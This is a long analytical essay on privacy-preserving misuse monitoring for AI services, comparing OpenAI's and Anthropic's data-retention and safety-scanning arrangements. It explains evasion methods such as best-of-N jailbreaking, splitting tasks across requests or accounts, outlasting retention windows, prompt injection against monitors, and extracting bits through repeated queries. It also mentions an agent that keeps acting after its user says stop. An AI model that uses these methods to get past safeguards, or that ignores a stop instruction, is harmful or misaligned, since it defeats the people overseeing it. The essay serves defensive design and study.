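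The service could instead tell the user what triggered the block. This lets an honest person rephrase the question, but it also helps an attacker find wording that gets through. Sharing the reason works best when the customer is an organization. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across requests, business customers receive the full alert while OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. A bank, for example, can look up the conversation in its own records and question the employee, but someone using a chatbot at home has no employer to follow up on an alert.

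A third option is to ask the user's permission to show the flagged text to a human reviewer. Honest users who need an answer have a reason to agree, but attackers will mostly decline, so this is better for clearing false alarms than for catching attackers. The provider also could not treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, or the consent would mean little. To stop users from submitting a tamer version, the TEE could sign a hash of the flagged conversation, much as Jin and colleagues do for every answer. The user would keep the text, and the reviewer would check whatever the user submits against the hash.

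Gloria Z suggests sending flagged text to a second private inference system that makes the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. It would handle only a thousandth of the traffic, so it could use a much larger model. If it confirmed 99% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 98 true flags and 1,000 false ones would remain in the example above, so about one in 11 would be real. A third check of the same quality would leave 97 true flags and 10 false ones.

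That arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent. When one classifier misjudges a chemistry question, the next often will too. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. The second system should therefore differ from the first in type as well as size.

The confidential-safety project proposes reporting some users to the authorities. When a classifier's confidence exceeds 99.9%, the software encrypts a report so that only a designated agency, such as the FBI for biological threats, can read it. The provider forwards the report but cannot open it.

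This is risky because a classifier's stated confidence may not match how often it is right on real traffic. If the classifier still flagged 0.1% of harmless requests at the 99.9% threshold, the FBI would receive 100,000 false reports a day from the service in the example. The reports contain the category, the confidence and a hash of the session ID, but no text, so the agency couldn't tell which reports were false either.

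For a single flag, the best default looks like blocking followed by a second protected check. Closing an account or calling the police should require more evidence, such as repeated confirmed flags or text that the user has agreed to share.

### Publishing the classifier or keeping it secret

Users have good reason to want the classifier published. A filter described as a defense against bioweapons could also flag criticism of a government, and the measurement alone would not reveal this. But anyone with a copy can test prompts against the classifier on their own computer as often as they like, and the provider can't stop them by closing an account. Jin and colleagues require a public filter, and they acknowledge that a malicious developer could use it to learn how to get misleading answers past the filter.

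Users also can't tell what a classifier flags by reading its published weights, which are billions of numbers. A written policy is easier to understand. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable classifiers that read such a policy each time they label a text. They beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5-thinking model in an internal test that counted a result as correct only if the model applied several policies correctly at once. But the smaller one missed 49% of the harmful texts in Faulkner and colleagues' tests. Even with a written policy, testing is the only way to find out what a classifier actually flags.

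A provider could therefore publish the policy and a hash of the classifier, and give the classifier only to an independent auditor. The auditor would test it on thousands of prompts, including political and medical ones, and publish the error rates. The user's app would then confirm that the service was running the version with the audited hash. Users would have to trust the auditor, who could still miss a hidden trigger such as one person's name. The 33-outcome limit caps what such a trigger could leak.

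Encryption can also hide the rules from outsiders. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a homomorphic system that compares encrypted text with encrypted reference data. The company running the check can't read the user's text, and someone who steals the reference data can't recover the rules from it. The system doesn't help users find out what the rules are.

Delayed publication might suit both sides better. A provider could publish each classifier after replacing it, much as Apple promises to release its server software within 90 days. Outsiders could then check whether past versions had flagged only what the policy allowed. Attackers would also learn from the old versions, and what they learned would be more useful if the new version closely resembled the old one.

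All of these arrangements slow down changes to a filter. Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges for private safety systems. When a new attack spreads, a provider wants to retrain its classifier within hours, but every new version has a new hash and may need a new audit. One compromise is to fix the code, the risk categories and the format of the signal in advance. The provider could then replace the weights quickly, as long as it logs each version and has it audited soon afterwards. Until that audit, users would have to rely on the fixed code and the 5-bit limit.

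## Detecting misuse spread over many requests

A filter that keeps no data can catch only misuse that is visible in a single request. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that such filtering was not enough for their strongest models. They could store conversations and compare them, but many of their business customers had paid to avoid this.

### What one request can hide

An attacker can split a task into parts that each look innocent. Someone who wants to break into a company might ask a model how a remote-login program works, then ask for a script that checks which version a server runs, then for an explanation of a published flaw in an old version. System administrators ask for the same things every day. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* similarly describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together may point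 to a cyberattack.

Combining weak clues can help a great deal. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and the attack takes eight requests, each five times as common among attackers as among other users. After one such request, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only 5 to a million. After all eight, they are

5^8 = 390,625 to a million,

which is a probability of about 28%. The calculation is optimistic because it treats the clues as independent, while a security engineer may have one good reason to make all eight requests. Even so, no filter that sees the requests separately could get anywhere near 28%.

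Repeated rewording is a cruder method. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

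With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

A filter that is ten times as good only forces the attacker to send about ten times as many prompts, which a simple program can do. (Real attempts are not fully independent, so some prompts would fail however often the attacker reworded them.)

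However, the failed attempts reveal the attacker. In the first row, the filter blocks about 297 of the 300 prompts. If the same filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a month gets about one flag. A toxicologist would get more flags, but rarely hundreds in an afternoon. The provider could therefore detect this attack by counting flags per account, without storing any text.

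Counters stop working when the attacker uses many accounts. The same 300 attempts spread over 100 accounts leave only three flags on each. Some attackers also use someone else's accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through stolen business credentials, which is hard to detect without watching traffic for unusual behavior.

Sometimes the user means no harm but the AI agent goes wrong. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. The agent's next step, such as deleting a folder, might be normal in another context. A monitor can detect the problem only if it still has the earlier instruction.

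Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. What it must retain depends on the behavior. A count of flags is enough to detect repeated rewording, and monitoring a drifting agent requires keeping the text only until the job ends. The main reason to keep weeks of readable conversation is to detect split tasks and coordinated accounts. Stored text also lets a provider search for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack, which counters don't allow.

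### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections to it

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days. These are the Mythos models and the more widely available Fable versions, which use the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic named best-of-N jailbreaking, espionage by governments, and extortion with stolen data as threats that become visible only across many requests.

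The rule affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. To use the new models, an organization had to turn on retention for at least one workspace, a separately managed area of its account. Its other workspaces could keep ZDR with older models. The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary Claude subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

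Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Besides limiting staff access, as described earlier, Anthropic lets eligible organizations add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

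These controls did not satisfy everyone. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that using a Mythos-class model would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would breach privacy rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its secret questions.

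According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company might lose business if its competitors didn't impose a similar one.

OpenAI imposed no such rule. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to look for patterns across requests while still offering ZDR. Its first testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI to Enhance Safety Processes for Paid Tool Customers*. The next day Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm reports of a similar plan. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes him as saying Anthropic had been working on it with more than 100 customers.

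Anthropic announced the plan in September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the AI consultancy Convective.

### The rules in force in December 2026

News reports conflict on what Anthropic changed. CX Today's headline says the company dropped the retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

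Anthropic's list of covered models includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9, and keeps 30 days as the default minimum retention period for all six models on every platform. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) exception for eligible customers' internal applications covers the three Fable models but does not mention the Mythos models, so the CX Today headline overstates it. Anthropic intends the exception as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and may withdraw it, for instance after misuse.

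Anthropic is rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases to eligible customers, and requesting access does not guarantee it, according to the company's access request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient, but the exception leaves it with roughly that protection when an eligible customer uses Fable with ZDR. The risk is smaller than it would be for the general public, because Anthropic knows these customers and limits them to internal use. But someone who stole one of their passwords would face only the single-request filters and whatever enforcement Anthropic can do without stored text.

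OpenAI offers its API customers several arrangements:

- By default, it logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to prevent harm.
- Customers with OpenAI's approval can have plain ZDR.
- They can also have ZDR with Private Safety Processing, for which they must set up storage of their own.
- Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted logs. It excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise.
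- Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Customers do not fully control which of these they get. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a customer, after written notice, and to move that customer to Private Retention. It can also impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore withdraw ZDR for future requests, which makes the promise weaker than the simple assurance in its August announcement.

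Even plain ZDR allows some short-term storage. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work when several prompts begin with the same text. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep the data it receives.

Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer plans, and the data settings for personal ChatGPT accounts have not changed. People with these accounts have the least bargaining power, and they remain under the oldest arrangement, in which OpenAI holds the text.

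### Inside Private Safety Processing

Convective describes the version with customer storage from OpenAI's implementation guide. Combined with OpenAI's own account, the path looks like this:

1. OpenAI's existing filters check each request on its own.
2. A safety classifier refers the interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
3. OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy.
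4. Automated systems compare related interactions and look for patterns of misuse.
5. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets a category and a severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal.

The customer must not delete the records early. OpenAI keeps the index, so it could presumably notice if a record went missing. This matters because the customer, or someone inside the customer's company, may be the attacker.

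Step 2 protects privacy, because most conversations never enter the store. But it also weakens the system against the very attacks that justify it. Suppose an attacker splits a task into ten requests so innocent that no classifier refers any of them, and the sampling policy picks 1% of requests at random. To see any connection, the monitor needs at least two of the ten. The chance that it gets them is

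1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.4%.

At a sampling rate of 10%, the chance is 26%. OpenAI could instead set the classifier to refer anything faintly suspicious, which would catch more split tasks but store many more ordinary conversations. This threshold probably affects both safety and privacy more than who stores the records.

An attacker can also evade this design simply by working slowly. If the records expire after 30 days, the monitor never has a complete record of a three-month attack.

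### Keys that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers hold encryption keys, but in practice the customer gives the provider's software standing permission to have records decrypted.

OpenAI explains the mechanism for a related product, Enterprise Key Management. OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content, and the customer's own key management service controls a master key that encrypts the data key. OpenAI can store the encrypted data key next to the content because neither is readable without the master key. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* explains that the company never needs the master key. Its software sends encryption and decryption requests to the customer's service, which it can do only after the customer has registered OpenAI's identity, written an access policy and attached that identity to it.

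If Private Safety Processing works in a similar way, the customer can withdraw the permission, after which OpenAI cannot read the stored records, and can have its key service record every request. Convective confirms that when the customer manages a key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Someone who stole the disk, or an OpenAI employee who could reach only the storage, could not read the records.

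But as long as the permission stands, OpenAI's software can get records decrypted, which it must do to compare them. The customer's log would show that the software had opened a record, but not whether it had then copied the text, searched it for something else or passed it to a person. So "our staff cannot see it" can be true even though OpenAI's systems can see the text, and staff who can change those systems may be able to get around that restriction.

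Whether the scan runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) therefore matters a great deal. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor the summary of the options in its developer documentation mentions one, and the preview does not specify whose machines run the scan. A customer should check the system's technical white paper for an attestation that the customer's own software can verify. Without one, the customer has to trust OpenAI about everything that happens after decryption.

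OpenAI is interested in the idea. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argued for attested safety checks in a talk for the computing association USENIX. But Tetali presented this as an open area of exploration, not as a description of Private Safety Processing.

### Appealing against a label

A business that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to share the relevant text from its own records. Under the general procedure in OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI may notify the user of an enforcement decision with details and reasons, the user can appeal by email, and OpenAI reverses the decision if the appeal succeeds.

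With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's reviewers start with little more than a label such as "cyberattack, high severity". They can't weigh the evidence unless the customer shares it, so even a customer with good evidence may have to give up some privacy to clear itself. A law firm may have to share text that belongs to a client. A signed hash of each stored record, like the one suggested earlier for single flagged requests, would let OpenAI check that the shared text is the original.

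The person who typed the prompt has no obvious role in this process. The alert goes to the organization, which may be that person's employer and which also holds the stored records. A worker who trusted ZDR to keep an awkward question private might be unhappy to learn that their employer's security team, rather than OpenAI's, could see it.

In Gogia's view, ZDR also moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Gogia says that Anthropic, under its original policy, wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the evidence and the investigation with the customer. A large bank already has people for this, but a ten-person software company that builds on OpenAI's API probably doesn't, and its alerts may go unread.

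### Inside Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic designed its system with large regulated companies. It consulted firms such as Mastercard and Comcast, as well as a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Customers choose which of the system's three parts to switch on: storage in their own cloud account, encryption keys they control, and fully automated review.

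Each part is optional, so no one can tell from the product's name alone how private a particular deployment is. A company that turned on only the first part would have its data in its own account but would not have asked for fully automated review.

The software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials, and sends any flags straight to the customer. Many of the companies Anthropic consulted wanted a human to confirm flags but insisted on using their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see legal files or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that the security team at a regulated firm now has to staff an alert queue.

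Sending flags to the customer works well if an outsider has stolen an employee's password, because the customer also wants to stop the thief, but it works badly if the customer is a front company set up by the attacker. OpenAI at least receives a category and a severity, which it can use to close the account. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it receives any signal of its own. Its real-time classifiers still apply, but the new system is meant to catch attacks designed to get past them.

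It is also unclear where the scan runs. Douglas spoke of "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software that the customer runs. One customer quoted in the announcement says it keeps custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic doesn't charge for the system but warns that cloud companies will bill customers for storage, reading and writing, and egress (moving data out of the cloud). The egress charge suggests that in at least some deployments, the records leave the customer's account for scanning. The announcement doesn't mention a TEE or attestation.

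Enterprise Frontier Safeguards involves a record that Anthropic's software has to read. A plain zero data retention policy leaves no record for anyone to steal or demand, so Anthropic overstates the system's privacy when it claims, as quoted by CX Today, that customers get "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)".

### The arrangements compared

The table describes each arrangement as the two companies present it. The last row assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

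| Arrangement | Stored text | Who controls the keys | Comparison across requests | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retention (Anthropic's default for covered models) | All prompts and answers, for at least 30 days, with Anthropic or the cloud platform | Anthropic or the platform; eligible customers can add their own | Yes | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
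| Plain ZDR (OpenAI) | None after processing, apart from the exceptions | Not applicable | No | Single-request safety signals |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Referred and sampled interactions, for 30 days, in the customer's storage | OpenAI, together with the customer if it manages a key | Yes, among stored interactions | Category and severity |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged content and a sample of requests, at OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | Yes, among stored interactions | Category and severity, unless the law requires review |
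| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Monitoring data for a rolling window, in the customer's cloud account | The customer | Yes | No routine access to text |

OpenAI keeps and reviews suspected child sexual abuse images under all its arrangements, including zero data retention (ZDR). A false alarm can therefore lead to a stranger looking at an innocent family photo or a doctor's clinical photo.

### What a customer can check

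A customer can verify some of this directly. It can see that encrypted records arrive in its storage and expire on time, and it can use its key service to check when the provider asked to open one. It can test the alerts by having its own staff imitate an attack split over several days. This improves on plain retention, in which the customer sees almost nothing.

The limits of the scan are much harder to confirm. A customer cannot tell from its storage bucket whether the monitor looks only for the listed kinds of misuse, or whether the provider made a separate copy of the prompt when the model first processed it. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or said whether a court in a case against the AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers. Gogia seems right that the architecture is feasible and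 that the difficulty is in verifying it.

Attested hardware could close much of this gap. The monitor would run in a TEE, and the customer's key management service would release the key only to a program with an approved measurement. The customer would then know which program had opened the records, and an auditor could read its code to confirm that it sends out only a category and a severity. Where the records are stored would matter much less, because OpenAI could do little with an encrypted file on its disk if only the approved program could get the key.

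Such a monitor would be harder to build than a single-request filter, because it depends on records stored outside the TEE. Whoever runs the storage could withhold incriminating records or supply an outdated set. The monitor would need a signed, numbered list of records to detect that some were missing. Tetali also lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems, and both are harder to handle if no engineer can look at the data.

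The customer would still have to know what the program is supposed to look for. This matters more here than for a single-request filter, because software that compares a month of someone's conversations can infer an illness, a job search or a source's identity that no single message reveals.

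## Proving what a monitor is allowed to look for

A language model can search conversations for almost anything a person can describe in a sentence. A provider might tell it to flag every user who tries to make a biological weapon. If the provider changed the instruction to "flag every user who criticizes the government", the same model would search for political views. Customers can't see the instructions, so they wouldn't know about the change.

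There are sometimes good reasons to monitor political conversations. Before the 2024 U.S. elections, Anthropic had its model Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, group them by topic and help staff look for abuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that most of the activity Anthropic removed was campaigning, which its rules forbid. But a company that wanted a list of one party's supporters could have begun with the same search. Anthropic acknowledges in *Clio* (2024), its announcement of the grouping tool, that such a system could be used for inappropriate monitoring.

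Attestation can prove what a monitor is allowed to look for only if the measurement covers the monitor's instructions. Providers would prefer to search for new threats by sending instructions to a monitor that is already running, but the measurement would not cover those instructions.

### A plan that both sides sign

A 2026 workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, proposes a way to lock the monitoring scope, which is the list of things a monitor may look for. The provider and a business customer jointly write and sign a plan that specifies the input data, the programs and model instructions to run, and the output. An open language model then carries out the plan inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Neither side can change the scope without a new signature from the other.

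The designers also call this kind of arrangement an "auditor in a box". It works as follows:

1. The TEE generates a key pair, publishes the public key with its attestation and keeps the private key to itself.
2. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the ciphertext.
3. To search the logs, the provider sends the TEE the signed plan, the encrypted logs and a query.
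4. The TEE checks the query against the plan and refuses to run it if it is out of scope.
5. If the query passes, the TEE runs it on the decrypted logs and releases only the agreed output.

The provider can therefore compare a month of conversations without being able to read its own archive. This is a compromise with zero data retention (ZDR), because the encrypted logs exist and anyone who broke into the TEE could read them.

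The customer still has to trust the provider not to keep a readable copy at step 2, unless the AI model that answers the prompts also runs in a TEE.

Step 4 is weak in a different way, because a language model may have to decide whether a query fits the plan. If the plan permits searches for "extremism", which queries pass depends on how the model interprets that word. The two sides could instead sign the exact wording of every permitted query, and a simple program could compare each query with the signed text character by character. They would need new signatures for every new threat, but that seems worth the trouble for a short list of serious dangers.

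The private key is also tied to one program on one chip. Unless the designers add a way to transfer the key, a broken chip or a software update would make all the stored logs unreadable.

A bank can negotiate a plan like this with an AI company, but the millions of people who use a chatbot at home can't. A regulator or consumer group would have to sign the plan on their behalf, and their apps could check for that signature before sending anything.

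### Work chats and personal chats

In the designers' worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chats, and an AI company may ask only what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal. The TEE checks this question against the agreed rules, and an open model labels each chat. A fixed program then scans the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three. After a final check against the policy, the company receives only the totals.

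The minimum of three does little to protect the user here. Suppose the user uploads 20 chats, 18 about work and 2 personal. The program withholds the second number because it is below three, but a company that knows the total can subtract 18 from 20. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the same problem in a report on 100 conversations. If 70% are rated "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must have been rated "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. But in the worked example, all the chats come from the same person. A minimum group size is meant to keep individuals from being singled out, so it has to count people rather than chats.

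The designers have built an open-source prototype that runs the whole process on a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil, the private AI service described earlier. Outsiders can compare the machine's attestation with the published software. The prototype keeps a permanent record of plans, signatures and decisions, but not of the chats themselves. It also includes tools for drafting a plan and estimating how often an instruction would raise false alarms.

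The prototype is still only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase everything. Its designers also point out that nobody with a real interest in defeating it has tried to. It is good evidence that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of how they would hold up under attack.

### How much yes-or-no answers can reveal

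The strictest plan releases one bit per run, a "yes" or a "no". A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this, so the limit holds even if the language model misbehaves. But the limit applies to each run separately, so several runs together can release more than one bit.

Each well-chosen question halves the number of people who fit the answers, so 33 questions can single out one person among 2^33, or about 8.6 billion.

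| Group | Number of people | Answers needed to single out one |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 1,000 | 10 |
| A large city | 1 million | 20 |
| The world | 8 billion | 33 |

If a monitor released one bit a week, it could single out one employee of the company in ten weeks.

The plan therefore has to limit the number of questions. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system with such a limit. An outsider questions an AI auditor in a TEE about private data, such as a company's source code, and the auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers carry up to 2 bits, so a budget of 40 questions releases at most

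40 × 2 = 80 bits per session.

Eighty bits per session is too little to copy out a 256-bit secret key, but more than twice what is needed to single out one person on Earth. Four sessions could release up to 320 bits, which is enough for the key. A safe budget would have to cover every session and every plan that uses the same person's data, and the TEE would need to keep a running count of the bits released that the operator can't reset.

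How long an answer takes can also reveal something about the data. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same amount of time, for example 20 minutes, but has not built this.

A budget doesn't prevent a single intrusive question, such as "Has this user asked about abortion?" The plan also has to restrict the kinds of question, for instance by allowing questions about named accounts only for a few serious dangers. Agreeing on the questions in advance lets the customer check before signing whether any of them is intrusive and whether together they would identify someone.

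### Appeals inside the TEE

Since the provider can't read a flagged conversation to see if the flag is a false alarm, the TEE also handles appeals. The customer can submit a small correction that removes the flag, such as fixing a typo that triggered it. The customer can also propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag, such as whether what looks like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product. The TEE evaluates the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, so the provider never sees the text and can't use the appeal to widen its search.

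A dishonest customer could keep appealing with small edits until one was accepted. To expose this, the TEE records every appeal, including failed ones, in a public ledger. A long series of rejections would distinguish a cheat from an honest customer, who would have only an occasional correction on record.

The designers argue that the monitor can be more sensitive because, if a flag is wrong, evidence that would clear the user must exist somewhere. This seems too optimistic. A novelist who asks how a poison works may have nothing in writing to prove that the novel exists. Appeals also take time, and the hypothetical service described earlier raised about 100,000 false alarms a day, each of which an innocent person would have to appeal.

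The ledger also creates a leak. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the TEE writes a public summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A few words of free text can carry far more than one bit. Having the model choose from a fixed list of reasons would be safer.

### Text that manipulates the monitor

A language model receives both its instructions and the conversation it is judging as text, so words in the conversation can affect it as instructions would. This is called prompt injection. A user might try it to get a dangerous conversation past the monitor, and a provider might try it to make the monitor reveal more than the plan allows. Using an open model makes this easier, because either side can practice on an identical copy.

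The designers suggest approving several models in the plan and having the TEE choose one at random for each run. A manipulative text would then have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a secret filter against manipulation, which the other side could not study in advance. But this filter would be unreviewed code with access to someone else's data, so the TEE would have to stop it from changing anything and limit its output to a few bits.

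Rowstron doesn't think a filter can keep such text out without making the audit worse, since the auditor has to read the files to judge them. Instead, the system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, so an attempt to cheat leaves evidence. That may deter a company that could end up in court, but probably not an attacker with a throwaway account.

Strict output limits protect privacy even when someone successfully manipulates the monitor, because it can still release only a yes or a no. But that answer may be wrong, so a provider shouldn't rely on the monitor as its only defense against a determined attacker.

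### Clio and the minimum group size

Regulators often want to know how people in general use AI, not what one person did. Anthropic built Clio for such questions and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted help with. Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a title and a short description for each group. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

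Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs Claude to leave private details out of its answers and out of its descriptions of groups. It also drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any group whose description contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial chats, it assigned 94% to the right category.

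Clio can also find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. It uncovered a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation broke the rules. When a group of conversations looks suspicious, Anthropic's safety staff can review the individual accounts behind it.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a poorly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Claude also tended to find a problem whenever a question asked for one. It might label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the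 answer contained no hedging. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit option such as "nothing notable". The questions in a monitoring plan could cause the same errors even if both sides had signed the plan.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from them, and the specialists failed to identify anyone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this test does not settle whether users can be identified. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and added conversations of their own. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked less often when the dataset was larger.

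Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Nobody has shown the attack working on the live system, but the experiment shows that a minimum group size offers little protection if an attacker supplied most of the group.

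### What differential privacy adds

A minimum group size also fails when someone compares two reports. Suppose a company reports that 30 of its users asked about bankruptcy. One user then leaves, nothing else changes, and the next report gives 29. Both numbers are above a minimum of 20, but anyone who knows who left can tell that this person asked about bankruptcy.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the results. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record, and let M be the program that produces the report. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible reports,

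Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Any result must be almost as likely without a person's record as with it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much these two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11. An ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 5 allows 148, which is little protection.

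In the bankruptcy example, the two reports might show 31 and 30, or 28 and 32, so the difference between them no longer reveals what the person who left had asked. This holds even if an attacker knows or planted every other record. A minimum group size can't guarantee this protection.

Differential privacy can also track the total privacy loss from repeated questions, because the values of ε add up. Ten reports with an ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of at most 5. A plan could set a limit on the total for the year, with no more questions answered once the reports reach it.

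Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give Clio a formal guarantee of this kind because it produces rich written descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Google that provides such a guarantee by restricting what the descriptions can draw on. The system groups similar conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group, and skips groups that then appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each one from a prepared list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description using only the most common keywords.

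The model that writes the description never sees a conversation, so it has no private details to leak. A manipulated model in the earlier step could do little more than choose the wrong keywords. Unlike Clio's protections, the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. The descriptions are less detailed, however, because a handful of common keywords can't convey everything a reader of the conversations would notice.

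URANIA's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who discussed an illness in 20 conversations could have an effective ε 20 times as large. It also covers only the published descriptions. The provider still has the original conversations unless the analysis runs in a TEE on encrypted logs.

Differential privacy also cannot help catch a lone attacker, because its purpose is to hide the effect of any one record. Even without added noise, Clio is a poor tool for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Summaries are better for showing a regulator broad trends. Catching individual threats requires a monitor that is allowed to look at individual conversations within an agreed scope.

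### A language model as a neutral third party

Two business owners who want to know which of them earns more, without telling each other how much, could both show their books to an accountant they trust. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the accountant's job to a language model. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs.

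Cryptography can already compare two numbers privately, so a model is more useful for questions that nobody can turn into a formula. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores users' private data carelessly, while the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model examines the code and the database and may answer only "YES" or "NO".

The proposal rests on three assumptions:

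- The model keeps no memory of the data after it has answered.
- Fixed rules control everything that goes in and out, and the parties can verify those rules.
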